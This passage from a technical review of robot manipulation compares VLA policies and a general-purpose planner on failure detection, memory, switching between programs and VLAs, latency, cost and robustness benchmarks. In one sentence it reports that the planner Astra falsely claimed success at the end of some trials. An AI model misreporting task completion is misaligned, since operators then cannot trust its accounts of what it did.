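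Missed successes did less damage, but the test understated the harm they do. Its errors were independent, so a detector that missed a finished step would probably recognise it at the next check. A real detector that fails to detect the cup in the sink is likely to miss it again in the next image, and the VLA keeps acting on an instruction it has already carried out.

Current VLMs misjudge whether an attempt succeeded more often than this loop can easily tolerate. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 VLMs on 2,197 recorded robot attempts from 14 sources. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of successes and failures that a model recognises, so guessing scores 0.5. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. On assembly tasks, where success may depend on whether a peg is fully seated, no model scored above 0.60.

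When the images were ambiguous, the models tended to report success, which is the more harmful error in Hu and colleagues' loop. More reasoning did not correct this. Cropping the images to the region that showed whether the robot had succeeded raised the best model's score by about two percentage points.

Training a detector on a particular robot may work much better. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports 95.2% balanced accuracy on 268 unseen episodes from one robot model, at 0.26 seconds per judgement. But in Navasardyan and colleagues' tests, models trained to detect robot failures did worse than nearly all the general-purpose ones. A high score on one robot is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work well on another, and anyone using one needs labelled attempts from their own robot to check it.

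A robot can detect some failures without a VLM. For example, if the gripper's fingers have closed completely, they are not holding a cup. Measuring the gap between the fingers is a fast and reliable way to check this, but it does not show whether the gripper has picked up the wrong cup.

### What the planner sees and remembers

In Hu and colleagues' tests, adding a plain text description of the scene to the camera images did not help the planner. But when the VLM first located each object and then used those locations to write the description, success on long tasks rose by nine percentage points over images alone. Adding contacts instead raised it by almost 14 points. Although the images in principle already show where everything is, the planner evidently had trouble extracting spatial details from them, especially whether the gripper was touching an object.

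Remembering more of the current episode made little difference. Success on long tasks was 59.9% with one remembered step, 57.8% with five and 59.0% with the whole episode. The paper gives 58.2% for three steps, but its other tables give 52.4% for the same system. The 58.2% figure and its margin of error are identical to those for Flash-Lite, so it may be a copying mistake. With either figure, success does not rise steadily with memory length.

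This result applies to tabletops where every object stays in view. If a cup is under a cover, as in some RoboMME tasks, the planner needs a record of where the cup went.

Hu and colleagues ran the robot ten times on a task and had a VLM summarise what the VLA could and could not do. Using the summary of these earlier runs raised success on long tasks from 52.4% to 60.0%, but summaries of the current episode did not help. Because the system had practised the task it was tested on, the result shows the value of rehearsal more than of memory in general.

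Sharma and colleagues found a similar benefit for Astra acting without a VLA. Astra wrote notes from a successful episode and revised them after graded attempts. The revised notes raised its score on five tasks from 53.5% to 72.0%. On another task, Astra had failed all five trials. It succeeded in three of five with notes based on those failures, and in all five with revised notes. Astra did not get better at recognising failure, however. It falsely claimed success at the end of 12 of 50 trials without notes and 13 of 50 with the revised notes.

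### Switching between a program and a VLA

So far, the planner has responded to a failure by giving the same VLA another instruction. It can also hand the work to something else, such as a program, so the second try is less likely to fail for the same reason. A VLA is usually better at contact, such as closing the fingers around a handle, while a program is better at moving to a position it can calculate, such as a point 10 cm above the sink.

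In *CarryOn*, when the robot loses its grip on an object, a program pauses the VLA, opens the gripper and locates the object again. The program tries several grasps, checking the gap between the fingers after each lift, and brings the object near its destination. The VLA then resumes with its original instruction.

*RoboDuo* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a second VLA for repairs. A language model writes a program that first has an ordinary VLA attempt the whole task. If a check finds the task incomplete, the program works through a list of short steps using the second VLA, which was trained on short clips of single skills, such as grasping or placing. The program allows three tries per step and never returns control to the first VLA.

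The system raised π0.5's success rate from 93.6% to 96.2% on LIBERO's long tasks, and from 32.1% to 39.3% on LIBERO-PRO, a version with moved objects and changed goals. A weaker VLA improved only from 5.0% to 5.7%, because the system can only complete tasks that one of the two VLAs has the skills to do.

In a test where a real robot had to put four fruits in a basket, the program switched to the second VLA if the robot dropped a fruit, held one for unusually long, or placed one without increasing the number in the basket. Successes rose from 11 to 16 out of 30 trials, which could be chance. The average number of fruits in the basket rose from 2.0 to 2.8.

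A program can also call a VLA as one of its functions and check the result itself. With invented function names, it might contain:

```python
for attempt in range(3):
    run_vla("pick up the blue cup")
    if finger_gap() > 0.005:    # metres: something is in the gripper
        break
    move_back()
```

The planner doesn't have to look at the scene between these tries. PyRUA-Lean, the former RoboDojo leader, writes programs that work this way. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (Si, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared it with an agent that called the same functions one at a time, with Astra as the planner in both cases. Across 700 simulated trials that included VLA skills, PyRUA-Lean succeeded in 71.7% and the other agent in 63.1%. In one trial, both agents dropped a moka pot, and only PyRUA-Lean recovered, by calculating the angle of the lid and turning the pot upright.

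Both agents had the same limit on planner calls, usually 40, so the one that did more per call could make more attempts. The simulator also reported to both agents when the task was complete, so the comparison is fair, but their success rates would probably be lower on a robot that has to detect completion itself.

*Stage by Stage* (Sun, Wang et al., 2026) gives the planner more control over the switching. Its system, STAGE, divides a task into stages, each with a fixed instruction and a completion condition. Every 40 robot commands, the planner, Astra, looks at the scene and decides whether to continue the stage, advance to the next one or start a recovery stage. It also chooses whether the VLA or a program moves the robot next, so within one stage the VLA might grasp a cup and a program might then carry it to the sink.

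The VLA keeps its instruction and its recent images throughout a stage, including images recorded while the program was moving the arm. The software clears the old images at the start of a new stage.

Sun and colleagues tested variants of the system on 16 household tasks from RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchens, with five trials each. The VLA was Xiaomi-Robotics-1.

| Version | Successes in 80 trials |
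|---|---|
| VLA and programs, free to alternate | 43 |
| VLA only | 36 |
| Programs only | 13 |
| One or the other for a whole stage | 29 |
| VLA loses its images and may get new wording at each call | 28 |
| Earlier system with the same planner and VLA | 24 |

The table is stronger evidence for STAGE as a whole than for mixing programs with a VLA. When the planner had to choose either programs or the VLA for a whole stage, it used programs in only two of the 80 trials. That version was nearly the same as the VLA-only version, yet it had seven fewer successes. Adding programs to the VLA produced seven more successes, so chance or small differences in the setup could explain that gain.

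Programs contributed more when the VLA was weaker. RLDX-1 alone succeeds on only 5% of such tasks, while STAGE with RLDX-1 reached 35%. Programs accounted for about half of the stretches of movement that made progress with RLDX-1, compared with 30% with Xiaomi-Robotics-1.

Looking at the scene every 80 commands instead of every 40 cut the average time per task from 30.3 to 15.3 minutes and lowered the number of successes only from 43 to 41. At every 120 commands, the average time fell to 13.6 minutes and the number of successes to 38.

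STAGE started the most recovery stages on the tasks it failed most often. On tasks with a success rate below 50%, it averaged roughly six to ten recoveries per trial. Many of these tasks involved thin objects, such as a straw, or sustained contact, such as stirring vegetables. Neither the VLA nor the programs could handle these reliably, so switching between them mostly led to another failed attempt.

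## Meeting the robot's time limits and counting the cost

At 50 hertz, a 50-command chunk lasts one second, and the next chunk has to be ready by then, or the arm runs out of commands and stops. π0.5 easily meets this deadline, taking less than a tenth of a second per chunk on a good graphics card. A general-purpose model that needs 40 seconds per decision misses it. If the cup is on a conveyor belt moving at 10 cm per second, it travels four metres in that time.

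### Delays outside the model

The model is only one source of delay. In *Toward Real-Time VLAs*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured other delays on a two-armed robot running π0.5. The camera stamped each image 17.7 milliseconds late, and the image took another 32.8 milliseconds to reach the computer. The model then took 61.6 milliseconds, and the arm began to follow a new command 15.3 milliseconds after receiving it. The total is about 127 milliseconds, excluding network transfer and queues.

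The team later cut the model's share by 64%, to 22.0 milliseconds, but this shortened the whole path by only 31%. Joint-angle readings arrived 26.4 milliseconds late, about half the delay of the images, so the network also received images and joint angles from slightly different moments.

### Computing the next chunk while the arm moves

In *synchronous* control, the simplest arrangement, the robot executes part of a chunk, then stops and waits for the next one. An *asynchronous* controller computes the next chunk while the arm is moving, which removes the pauses and shortens the robot's reaction time.

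In *VLASH*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2025) calculated the worst-case reaction time, which occurs when something changes just after the camera takes a picture. Let L be the time one prediction takes and D the time the robot takes to execute a chunk. A synchronous robot has to finish the current prediction, execute the whole chunk and make another prediction, which takes D + 2L. An asynchronous robot that starts each prediction as soon as the last one ends needs only 2L. With π0.5 on an H100, a data-centre GPU, L was 23.2 milliseconds and D was 500 milliseconds, so the worst case fell from 546.4 to 46.4 milliseconds. A faster GPU alone could not have achieved this, because the synchronous robot would still move blindly for 500 milliseconds even if prediction were instant. Neither figure includes the camera and arm delays that Wu and colleagues measured.

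Under asynchronous control, the commanded position can jump when the software switches from one chunk to the next. The network computes the new chunk from an earlier image, and the new path may go to the right of a bottle while the old one goes to the left. In one of Wu and colleagues' shirt-folding trials, the commanded angle of a single joint jumped by 0.8 radians, or about 46 degrees.

*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* describes *real-time chunking* (RTC), which makes the new chunk continue the old one. With RTC, π0.5 takes 97 milliseconds per prediction, and a local network adds 10 to 20. At 50 hertz, the arm therefore executes about six more commands from the old chunk before the new one arrives. RTC keeps those six commands as the start of the new chunk and has π0.5 fill in the rest, much as image generators fill in a missing part of a picture.

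Fixing six commands did not always prevent the new chunk from following a different plan, so RTC also pulls later commands towards the old chunk, with a weight that shrinks from one command to the next. If the robot executes 25 commands per chunk, the seventh command has a weight of 0.88, the sixteenth 0.19 and the twenty-fifth almost zero, while the last 25 are not pulled at all. At each flow-matching step, the software adds a correction to the predicted velocity in proportion to these weights. Computing the correction increases the prediction time from 76 to 97 milliseconds.

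The RTC team tested the method on six real tasks, including lighting a candle with a match and plugging in an Ethernet cable. They added 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay to imitate a larger model or a distant server. RTC worked equally well at every delay, while the synchronous robot got steadily slower as the delay grew. Averaging overlapping chunks under added delay made the arm shake so much that it triggered its safety stop.

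VLASH changes the network's input instead. If the gripper is at 10 cm and the arm will execute two more commands of 0.5 cm each before the switch, the software inputs 11 cm as the gripper's position, so the network plans from where the arm will be. VLAs tend to rely on the images and ignore the joint state, so Tang and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on examples that pair one image with several later states and the actions that followed each. The method adds no computation at run time, but it doesn't predict changes in the rest of the scene, so the network plans as if a moving ball were still where the last image showed it.

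With VLASH, π0.5 returned 11 of 20 ping-pong serves, while the synchronous version, plain asynchronous switching and RTC returned none. All four ran on the same laptop GPU and moved the robot at double speed.

Wu and colleagues compared six asynchronous methods on folding T-shirts, with π0.5 as the base model and 30 trials each.

| Method | How it joins the chunks | Successes | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
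| Legato | Trains the network to continue the old chunk | 29 | 74 s |
| VLASH | Gives the network the arm's predicted state | 28 | 78 s |
| Temporal smoothing | Blends the old chunk into the new one | 23 | 94 s |
| Plain switching | Does nothing | 19 | 124 s |
| RTC built into training | Trains with simulated delays and fixed first commands | 19 | 129 s |
| RTC at run time | Corrects each prediction | 18 | 134 s |

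The top two are clearly ahead of the bottom three, which are too close together to rank. RTC's result conflicts with its developers' findings. Smoothing did better than RTC here, although averaging had failed badly in the developers' tests. Wu and colleagues added no delay, which may explain part of the difference. They also ran each method at the settings that had worked best for it in preliminary trials, so predictions per second ranged from one to three. Anyone choosing a method should test it with the delay their own robot will have.

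Taking fewer flow-matching steps can also save time. Wu and colleagues reached 22.0 milliseconds by replacing π0.5's ten equal steps with a long one and a short one, because the predicted velocity changes little until near the end. Successes fell from 29 to 26 with Legato, which had been using five steps, and from 23 to 21 with smoothing. Either drop could be due to chance, but the mismatch between chunks also grew by about 20%.

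### Waiting for a general-purpose model

These methods deal with delays of a fraction of a second. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra took an average of 28.4 minutes per RoboDojo episode, more than ten times as long as the starVLA family of trained policies. On LIBERO-Plus it took 7.8 minutes, about nine times as long. The evaluation settings differed, so these ratios are approximate. On a real robot, repeated corrections made some attempts last about 20 minutes.

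The time per decision also varies a lot. In Jedlicki and colleagues' memory tests, a call to Astra took 18.3 seconds on average, but the slowest 5% took more than 45 seconds to generate and the longest took 77. *GPT-6 Astra Is a Native Visuo-Tactile Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) reports a typical response time of about 15 seconds, with one response in ten taking more than 44. Those figures leave out failed requests, which a working robot would also have to wait for.

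Walking is the extreme case. In Galbot's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, Astra chose the body movements of a simulated humanoid robot. A 30-second walk took 250 calls averaging 39.9 seconds each, or about 2.75 hours in total. The simulation was paused during each call. The robot moved for 0.12 seconds per call, so Astra would have to be roughly 330 times faster to keep up. A trained planner for the same robot needs about 0.08 seconds. The robot also ended the walk 6.5 metres short of its goal.

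The table converts these delays into distance travelled by a cup on a belt moving at 10 cm per second.

| Controller | Delay | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 with VLASH, worst case | 46 ms | 0.5 cm |
| π0.5 with RTC, worst case | 97 ms | 1 cm |
| π0.5, synchronous, worst case | 546 ms | 5.5 cm |
| Astra in the memory tests, average call | 18.3 s | 1.8 m |
| Astra controlling a walk, average call | 39.9 s | 4.0 m |

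The last two rows are averages for a single call. If the cup moves just after Astra has received an image, the robot may need two calls and a movement before it reacts.

### What a paused simulator hides

Most simulators pause the simulated world while the model computes. If Astra reasons for 40 seconds and the arm then takes two seconds to reach for a cup on a conveyor belt, the cup moves 20 cm in such a simulator but 4.2 metres on a real belt at the same speed. A benchmark's time limit may not include this computing time. Jedlicki and colleagues' test allows 1,300 steps, or 65 seconds of simulated time, but an average episode involved almost three minutes of waiting for Astra.

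Pausing removes only the delay, and moving objects can still be hard to handle. Zhang and colleagues describe a RoboDojo episode in which Astra tried to take an object from a conveyor belt and missed.

VLAs also benefit from pausing the simulator, though much less. A real synchronous robot stops abruptly between chunks, which a paused simulator doesn't show. When Tang and colleagues simulated delays on LIBERO, π0.5 with VLASH scored 97.2% at a delay of one command and 94.6% at three, compared with 96.8% for the synchronous version without delay. LIBERO's scenes change slowly, so a short delay matters little there. In a simulator with tasks such as throwing and catching, a small test policy with a delay of four commands succeeded 81.7% of the time using VLASH and 51.2% using plain switching.

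### Tokens and money

Published costs for similar-looking tasks differ more than tenfold. The table gives averages per episode for Astra. *RoboICL* (2026) had Astra pick up named objects in five RoboDojo layouts.

| Test | Tokens | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Jedlicki and colleagues, memory tasks | Not totalled | $0.39 |
| Si and colleagues, writing code | 0.28 million (input only) | $0.74 |
| Si and colleagues, one function per call | 0.79 million (input only) | $1.63 |
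| *RoboICL*, picking up objects | 0.99 million | None |
| Zhou and colleagues, four LIBERO-Plus tasks | 1.05 million | None |
| Galbot, RoboDojo with π0.5 | 12.5 million | None |
| Galbot, RoboDojo without π0.5 | 22.6 million | None |

An agent usually resends its whole history with every call. If each call adds 10,000 tokens, ten calls process 550,000 tokens in total and twenty process 2.1 million, almost four times as many.

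Providers charge much less for history they have already processed and stored, or *cached*. Jedlicki and colleagues paid $10 per million new input tokens, $1 per million cached ones and $50 per million output tokens. At those prices, a million input tokens cost $1.18 if 98% are cached and $2.80 if 80% are. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* found that about 98% of input tokens were cached and uses a rule of thumb of $1 per million tokens. In *GPT-6 Astra Is a Native Visuo-Tactile Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, more than 80% were cached, and 336 million tokens cost 7,505 yuan, or about $3 per million at seven yuan to the dollar.

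Papers also differ in which episodes they count. The two costs in the table from Si and colleagues cover only episodes that both of their agents solved, which leaves out the long failures. Galbot's token counts include failures and, at Jedlicki and colleagues' prices, come to about $29 per episode for Astra alone and $17 with π0.5. Astra alone succeeded in 26% of these episodes and the combination in 48%, so each success cost roughly $111 with Astra alone and $35 with the combination. Cost per success is more useful to someone who needs the task done, but few papers report it. None of these figures includes the cost of the robot or the people who look after it.

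### Fewer decisions and smaller models

The most direct remedy is to make each call produce more movement. Si and colleagues found that Astra made 8.7 calls per episode when it wrote short programs, compared with 17.0 when it called one function at a time. In one recorded placement, a single program replaced four calls by computing where to put a bowl, lowering it and releasing it. The program returned five lines of text and no image, which also kept the history short. URAI's reusable tools save calls in a similar way.

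Reusing earlier decisions can also reduce waiting. *RoboICL* describes a gate called Jev that approves steps for reuse, which the robot can then carry out without a new call to Astra. When the robot picked up objects in five layouts, this cut calls from 116 to 60 and the time spent waiting for Astra from 70 to 35 minutes, while successes rose from four to five. When it aligned blocks, waiting time fell by more than half, but successes fell from three to two. Fewer calls can also mean more movement. In one layout, the robot needed 13 calls instead of 15 but 103 steps instead of 75.

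Using a VLA for movement saves little if the general-purpose model still checks everything the VLA proposes. On simulated kitchen tasks, the Galbot team recorded a median of 108 requests per episode when Astra supervised π0.5 and 85 when Astra worked alone. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* recommends reviewing longer stretches of movement at a time.

A smaller planner reduces the price of each call. Si and colleagues used trial and error on 45 simulated task instances to train an open model with four billion parameters to write robot programs. Its success rate on 655 other instances rose from 18.8% to 44.1%, surpassing a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family that had not received this training. Astra succeeded in 71.7% of nearly the same set, so the small model still fails much more often. At two bytes per parameter, the small model takes up about 8 gigabytes, which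 fits on a gaming graphics card.

### On the robot or on a server

A VLA can already run close to the robot, as the ping-pong test on a laptop shows. The largest models need hardware that is hard to mount on a mobile robot, so they run on a server. The delay from a distant server can be acceptable for a VLA on tasks such as folding laundry, since RTC performed no worse with an extra 200 milliseconds, but it is too long for ping-pong.

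How much delay a task tolerates depends on what happens while the robot waits. Sorting and stacking blocks can take as long as the user will accept, because the blocks stay put and an arm under position control holds its pose. In other tasks, a tilted jug keeps pouring during the wait, a two-legged robot falls over, or a ball or a cup on a conveyor belt moves out of reach. A slow model can still direct the robot in these tasks if a fast local controller handles whatever can't wait. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that a humanoid robot handled objects this way, with Astra choosing what to do and a separate controller keeping the robot upright.

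The same division matters when the network connection fails. The RTC experiments included added delay but not a lost connection, so the rest of this paragraph is inferred from how these systems work. If a VLA runs on a server and the connection drops when the robot is halfway through a one-second chunk, the robot has half a second of commands left. After that, local software has to take over. Holding still is a sensible default for an arm above a table, but not for one that is pouring.

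A program already running on the robot may continue without the model. In Si and colleagues' setup, the agent's software stopped waiting for a program after 300 seconds but did not cancel it, and any new program joined a queue behind it. On a real robot, an arm could keep moving unsupervised, so the robot needs its own time limit for every program. A trained policy can take over if one is available locally. The Galbot team did this in simulation for a different reason, having π0.5 continue the task alone when Astra had used up its allowance of tokens or reviews.

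## Testing whether the robot copes with change

A robot can clear a counter reliably in the room where it trained and fail when someone moves a lamp. To interpret its success rate, a reader has to know what differed between training and testing. For the robot with the four cups, the differences fall into seven kinds:

- **Positions:** the blue cup stands 10 cm to the left of where it stood in the demonstrations.
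- **Objects:** the cups are a new shape, or a teapot stands among them.
- **Appearance:** the light is different, or someone has knocked a camera.
- **Wording:** the person asks the robot to "deal with the used mugs".
- **Task:** the robot has to stack the cups, which nobody demonstrated.
- **Building:** the counter is in another kitchen, which changes most of the above at once.
- **Robot:** the arm has different proportions or another kind of hand.

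No common test covers all seven.

| Test | What differs from training | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | Little beyond small shifts in position | Objects, appearance, wording, tasks, robot |
| LIBERO-Plus | Positions, extra objects, appearance, wording, the arm's starting pose | Tasks, robot |
| LIBERO-PRO | Positions and goals, among other things | Robot |
| RoboDojo, generalization tasks | In half the trials, objects, clutter, lighting and background | Tasks, robot |
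| RoboDojo, open-ended tasks | Tasks and wording | Robot, basic skills |
| RoboLab | Scenes, objects and tasks, with simulation in place of real recordings | Mostly pick-and-place |
| π0.5's home tests | Buildings, with their furniture and objects | Robot, kinds of chore |

### How a policy can score 98% and still fail

LIBERO's 40 standard tasks come in four groups of ten. *LeanWAM* (2026) describes one group that places the same objects in different layouts, one that varies the objects, one that varies the goal in a fixed scene, and one that chains several steps together. Policies usually train on demonstrations of all 40 tasks, and each task's test scene looks much like its training scenes, so the variety between tasks does little to test whether a policy copes with change.

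In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested policies trained on ordinary LIBERO, changing one test condition at a time. They moved the main camera, started the arm in a different pose, reworded the instruction, altered the lighting or the background, added image noise, and added or moved objects. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) counts 10,030 tasks in the resulting benchmark.

The table shows the success rates, in percent, that Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured or collected for *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?* The last column covers all seven changes. Cosmos Policy is a world action model and the others are VLAs.

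| Model | Original LIBERO | Camera moved | New starting pose | Reworded instruction | Objects added or moved | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 1.8 | 46.2 | 69.6 | 31.9 | 42.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.6 | 55.6 | 21.7 | 81.0 | 68.7 | 67.9 |
| X-VLA | 98.1 | 23.4 | 89.7 | 75.7 | 71.8 | 71.4 |
| ABot-M0 | 98.6 | 60.4 | 67.9 | 86.4 | 82.6 | 80.5 |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5 | 75.8 | 63.3 | 81.7 | 82.2 | 82.2 |
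| π0.5 | 96.9 | 75.4 | 77.5 | 85.6 | 85.7 | 85.7 |

X-VLA falls from 98.1% to 23.4% when the camera moves, possibly because it has learned to match pixels to fixed points on the table. A policy can learn to reach this way, without estimating where the camera is, if the main camera never moves during training. With a focal length of 500 pixels, turning the camera by 5 degrees shifts a cup near the image centre by 500 × tan 5°, or about 44 pixels. At a distance of 0.8 m, that corresponds to 0.8 × 44 / 500 = 0.07 m, so a policy that still relies on the old match reaches 7 cm to one side of the cup.

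A wrist camera helps a policy cope when the main camera is moved, because the wrist camera moves with the gripper. In Fei and colleagues' tests with a moved main camera, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 59.7% of trials, while a version without a wrist camera succeeded in 16.8%. Three policies with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43 to 67% of trials when the team replaced the main camera's image with a black one.

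Policies can also memorise where objects are. Adding objects to the table made little difference to five of the policies tested, including π0, but moving the object the robot had to handle sharply reduced their success.

Newer models do better. *OpenWAM* (2026) lists Qwen-RobotManip, a VLA, at 89.0% on LIBERO-Plus, and *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for its world action model, which scores 98.2% on the original LIBERO. Part of the progress may come from broader training data. *ZimaBlue* (2026) describes a model whose success rate with a moved camera rose from 58.1% to 95.4% after training on LIBERO-Plus's own data. Such training is useful if cameras will move in the robot's workplace, but the benchmark then no longer measures how the robot copes with unfamiliar changes, so scores from before and after the training shouldn't be ranked together.

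The software used to run a model also affects its score. π0 scored 53.6% in Fei and colleagues' benchmark results. When Zhang, Li and colleagues reran it in JAX, one of the two software frameworks in which the model is available, it scored 69.4%, and its success rate with a moved camera rose from 13.8% to 61.0%. *CogACT2* (2026) reports 84.4% for π0.5, while the table above has 85.7%. A lead of one or two points between scores from different papers is therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

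LIBERO-PRO is smaller than LIBERO-Plus, with 40 tasks by *VLA-GAUGE*'s count, but much harder for π0.5. In the RoboDuo experiments, π0.5 on its own succeeded in 32.1% of LIBERO-PRO trials. This is probably because a change of lighting or wording leaves the correct movement unchanged, while a new goal or a moved object requires a different one. A policy that has memorised its movements can therefore pass much of LIBERO-Plus but fail on LIBERO-PRO.

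### When the robot ignores the instruction

Rewording the instruction lowered performance surprisingly little in Fei and colleagues' tests. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97.1% to 81.5%, much less than when the arm started in a new pose. The policy might work with many phrasings of an instruction, or it might not be using the instruction at all.

To find out which, the team removed the instruction. On the LIBERO group that varies the objects, OpenVLA-OFT performed about as well with a blank instruction as with the real one. It did significantly worse only on the long tasks. The team then kept the scene the same but asked for a different object in it, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to keep picking up the original object. As in the lock-in experiments with π0.5, the training scenes had probably been enough to identify the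 task, so the policy could succeed without the instruction.

The "reworded instruction" column is therefore hard to interpret, since a policy that ignores language would also score well on it. A better test is to keep the scene fixed, change what the instruction asks for, and check whether the robot's behaviour changes to match. Fei and colleagues' models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may follow instructions better, but a high score on reworded instructions can't show that they do.

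### World action models and VLAs under the same disturbances

A model that predicts video might cope better with change because it has seen so much varied footage. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested this on LIBERO-Plus and on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, which they made by adding the same seven kinds of change to a benchmark for two-armed robots. The table shows the RoboTwin results. LingBot-VA is the predecessor of LingBot-VA 2.0, and MOTUS combines a video generator with a VLM that produces the actions. The last column is the altered score divided by the original one.

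| Model | Type | Original | With changes | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | World action model | 92.1% | 74.2% | 81% |
| MOTUS | Hybrid | 87.0% | 71.5% | 82% |
| π0.5 | VLA | 78.4% | 58.6% | 75% |
| X-VLA | VLA | 65.6% | 53.1% | 81% |

LingBot-VA led π0.5 by 13.7 points in the original scenes and by 15.6 points in the changed ones, so most of the lead cited in the paper as a sign of robustness existed before the changes. X-VLA, the weakest model in the table, kept the same share of its original success rate as LingBot-VA did. On LIBERO-Plus, π0.5 scored higher than both world action models tested.

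LingBot-VA succeeded in 87.9% of trials with extra objects on the table and 80.9% with noisy images, but in only 28.9% with a moved camera and 36.2% with a new starting pose. Video training seems to help a model much more with clutter and noise than with changes in geometry.

LingBot-VA is much slower than π0.5, which complicates the comparison. It took 5.2 seconds per prediction in the RoboTwin tests, compared with 63 milliseconds for π0.5. LingBot-VA's setting for real robots cuts this to 480 milliseconds by using far fewer denoising steps, but the robustness results were not obtained at that setting.

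*OpenWAM* reaches the opposite conclusion, that world action models fit familiar conditions better and VLAs generalise better. In its cleanest comparison, between two models without robot pretraining, the VLA StarVLA scored 74.1% on LIBERO-Plus and the world action model Fast-WAM scored 51.5%. The paper attributes this gap to errors that accumulate over a long predicted video. OpenWAM-α, the paper's own world action model, also did badly with moved cameras (33.8%) and noisy images (39.8%).

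But four other world action models in the same table score between 82% and 84%. Some trained on much more varied recordings of single-armed robots, and one predicts a single future frame instead of a video. *OpenWAM* concludes that the main question is whether the training data resembles the test conditions. That explanation fits the results of both studies better than a general advantage for either type of model.

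### RoboDojo's wider test

LIBERO-Plus mostly disturbs tasks that policies have already mastered, while RoboDojo adds harder tasks. Chen and colleagues trained and tested 30 policies on RoboDojo. They also had three expert operators control the simulated robot with virtual-reality equipment under the same rules. The table gives success rates as of 3 July 2026.

| Task group | What it tests | Best policy | Human operators |
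|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | Familiar tasks in changed scenes | 9.3% | 87.8% |
| Memory | Using something no longer in view | 12.1% | 74.3% |
| Precision | Narrow tolerances, such as inserting tubes | 12.0% | 64.0% |
| Long sequences | Many dependent steps | 14.9% | 74.3% |
| Open-ended instructions | New goals built from familiar skills | 1.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | | 8.8% | 76.0% |

Four different policies lead the five groups, so none was best in all of them. The operators each had over 1,000 hours of practice and had helped record the training data, which makes them a demanding standard. They scored 64% on precision, so some tasks are hard even for an expert using this equipment.

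The training data includes no demonstrations of the tasks in the open-ended group. For instance, the robot has often grasped objects in training, but it was never trained to pick up whichever object the instruction names. In September, publicly available policies still failed nearly all trials in this group.

Ten policies attempted 18 tasks on real robots, ten times each. The tasks used three types of two-armed robot, with six tasks per type. Each policy was trained separately for each type, so the experiment doesn't test whether a policy can transfer to an unfamiliar robot. Before every trial, an evaluator lined up the objects with a transparent picture of the intended layout. Three people then scored the recording without knowing which policy produced it.

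π0.5 came first, with 12.8% success, while human operators completed every trial. In September, *OpenWAM* reported 24.4% for OpenWAM-α on the same platform. Partial-credit scores were well above success rates (22.9 out of 100 for π0.5), so robots often completed some of the steps. In simulation, Chen and colleagues watched several policies fail to align a key and then carry out the insertion movement anyway. One policy, DM0, moved so erratically on the real arms that it needed close supervision, which its success rate of zero does not convey.

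### What a change of scene costs

RoboDojo's 12 generalization tasks measure how much a robot's performance drops when the scene changes. Half of the trials use the standard scene, and the other half change the background, lighting and target objects and add as many as 25 pieces of clutter. The demonstrations come from the standard scene, except for 100 recordings of simple pick-and-place movements in varied scenes.

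π0.5's partial-credit score fell from 20.92 in standard scenes to 5.82 in altered ones, so it kept 28% of its score. The median policy of the 30 kept about 10%. Some of these ratios mean little because the scores were close to zero to begin with (OpenVLA-OFT "improved" from 0.03 to 0.06). Among the nine policies that scored above 10 in standard scenes, the median was 17%. The best standard score, 21.98, belonged to Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, which kept just 7%.

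GPT-6 Astra held up better in altered scenes. Zhang and colleagues' leaderboard for their Astra tests averages the scores from standard and altered scenes, but each average still implies a minimum score for the altered ones. Astra averaged 88.1 for stacking blocks. Since it cannot have scored more than 100 in the standard scenes, it scored at least 2 × 88.1 − 100 = 76.2 in the altered ones. The same calculation for all 12 tasks gives an average of at least 18 in altered scenes, compared with 7 for the best of the 30 policies in July. Astra therefore kept at least 38% of its score when the scenes changed, and the true share may be much higher.

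This comparison leaves several things uncontrolled. Astra never trained on the standard scene, so it had no familiarity with that scene to lose. It also received task descriptions that the trained policies did not, and Zhang and colleagues ran it with one random seed, while most policies had three. The altered trials change everything at once, so they cannot show whether clutter, lighting or new objects lowered the scores. The share of its score that a policy keeps does not measure how useful the robot is, because a policy that almost always fails can still keep most of a very low score.

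Training a robot in many places is the obvious way to help it cope with new ones, and π0.5 is the best-known test of this approach. The robot cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in three real homes that were absent from its training data. That data included about 400 hours of household data from roughly 100 homes, as well as recordings of other robots and material from the web. In mock homes, the robot performed better as the number of homes in its training data increased. With about 100 homes, it did roughly as well as a version that had also trained in the test homes.

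These tests changed the building, the furniture and the objects, but kept the same robot and the same kinds of chore. π0.5 scored 12.8% on RoboDojo's real robots, where it had to learn harder tasks from 100 demonstrations each, all recorded on a standard test bench. Because the conditions were so different, that score doesn't contradict the results here.

### How much a success rate can tell

Tests on real robots are slow, so many papers report ten trials per task. Suppose a robot puts the cup in the sink in nine of ten trials. Its true success rate, the rate it would reach over thousands of trials, could be well below 90%. A standard way to calculate the plausible range is the Wilson interval:

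(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.9 and n = 10, the formula gives 0.79 ± 0.19, or roughly 60% to 98%. A robot with this result might fail anywhere from one time in fifty to two times in five.

| Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| 9 of 10 | 60–98% |
| 90 of 100 | 83–94% |
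| 900 of 1,000 | 88–92% |

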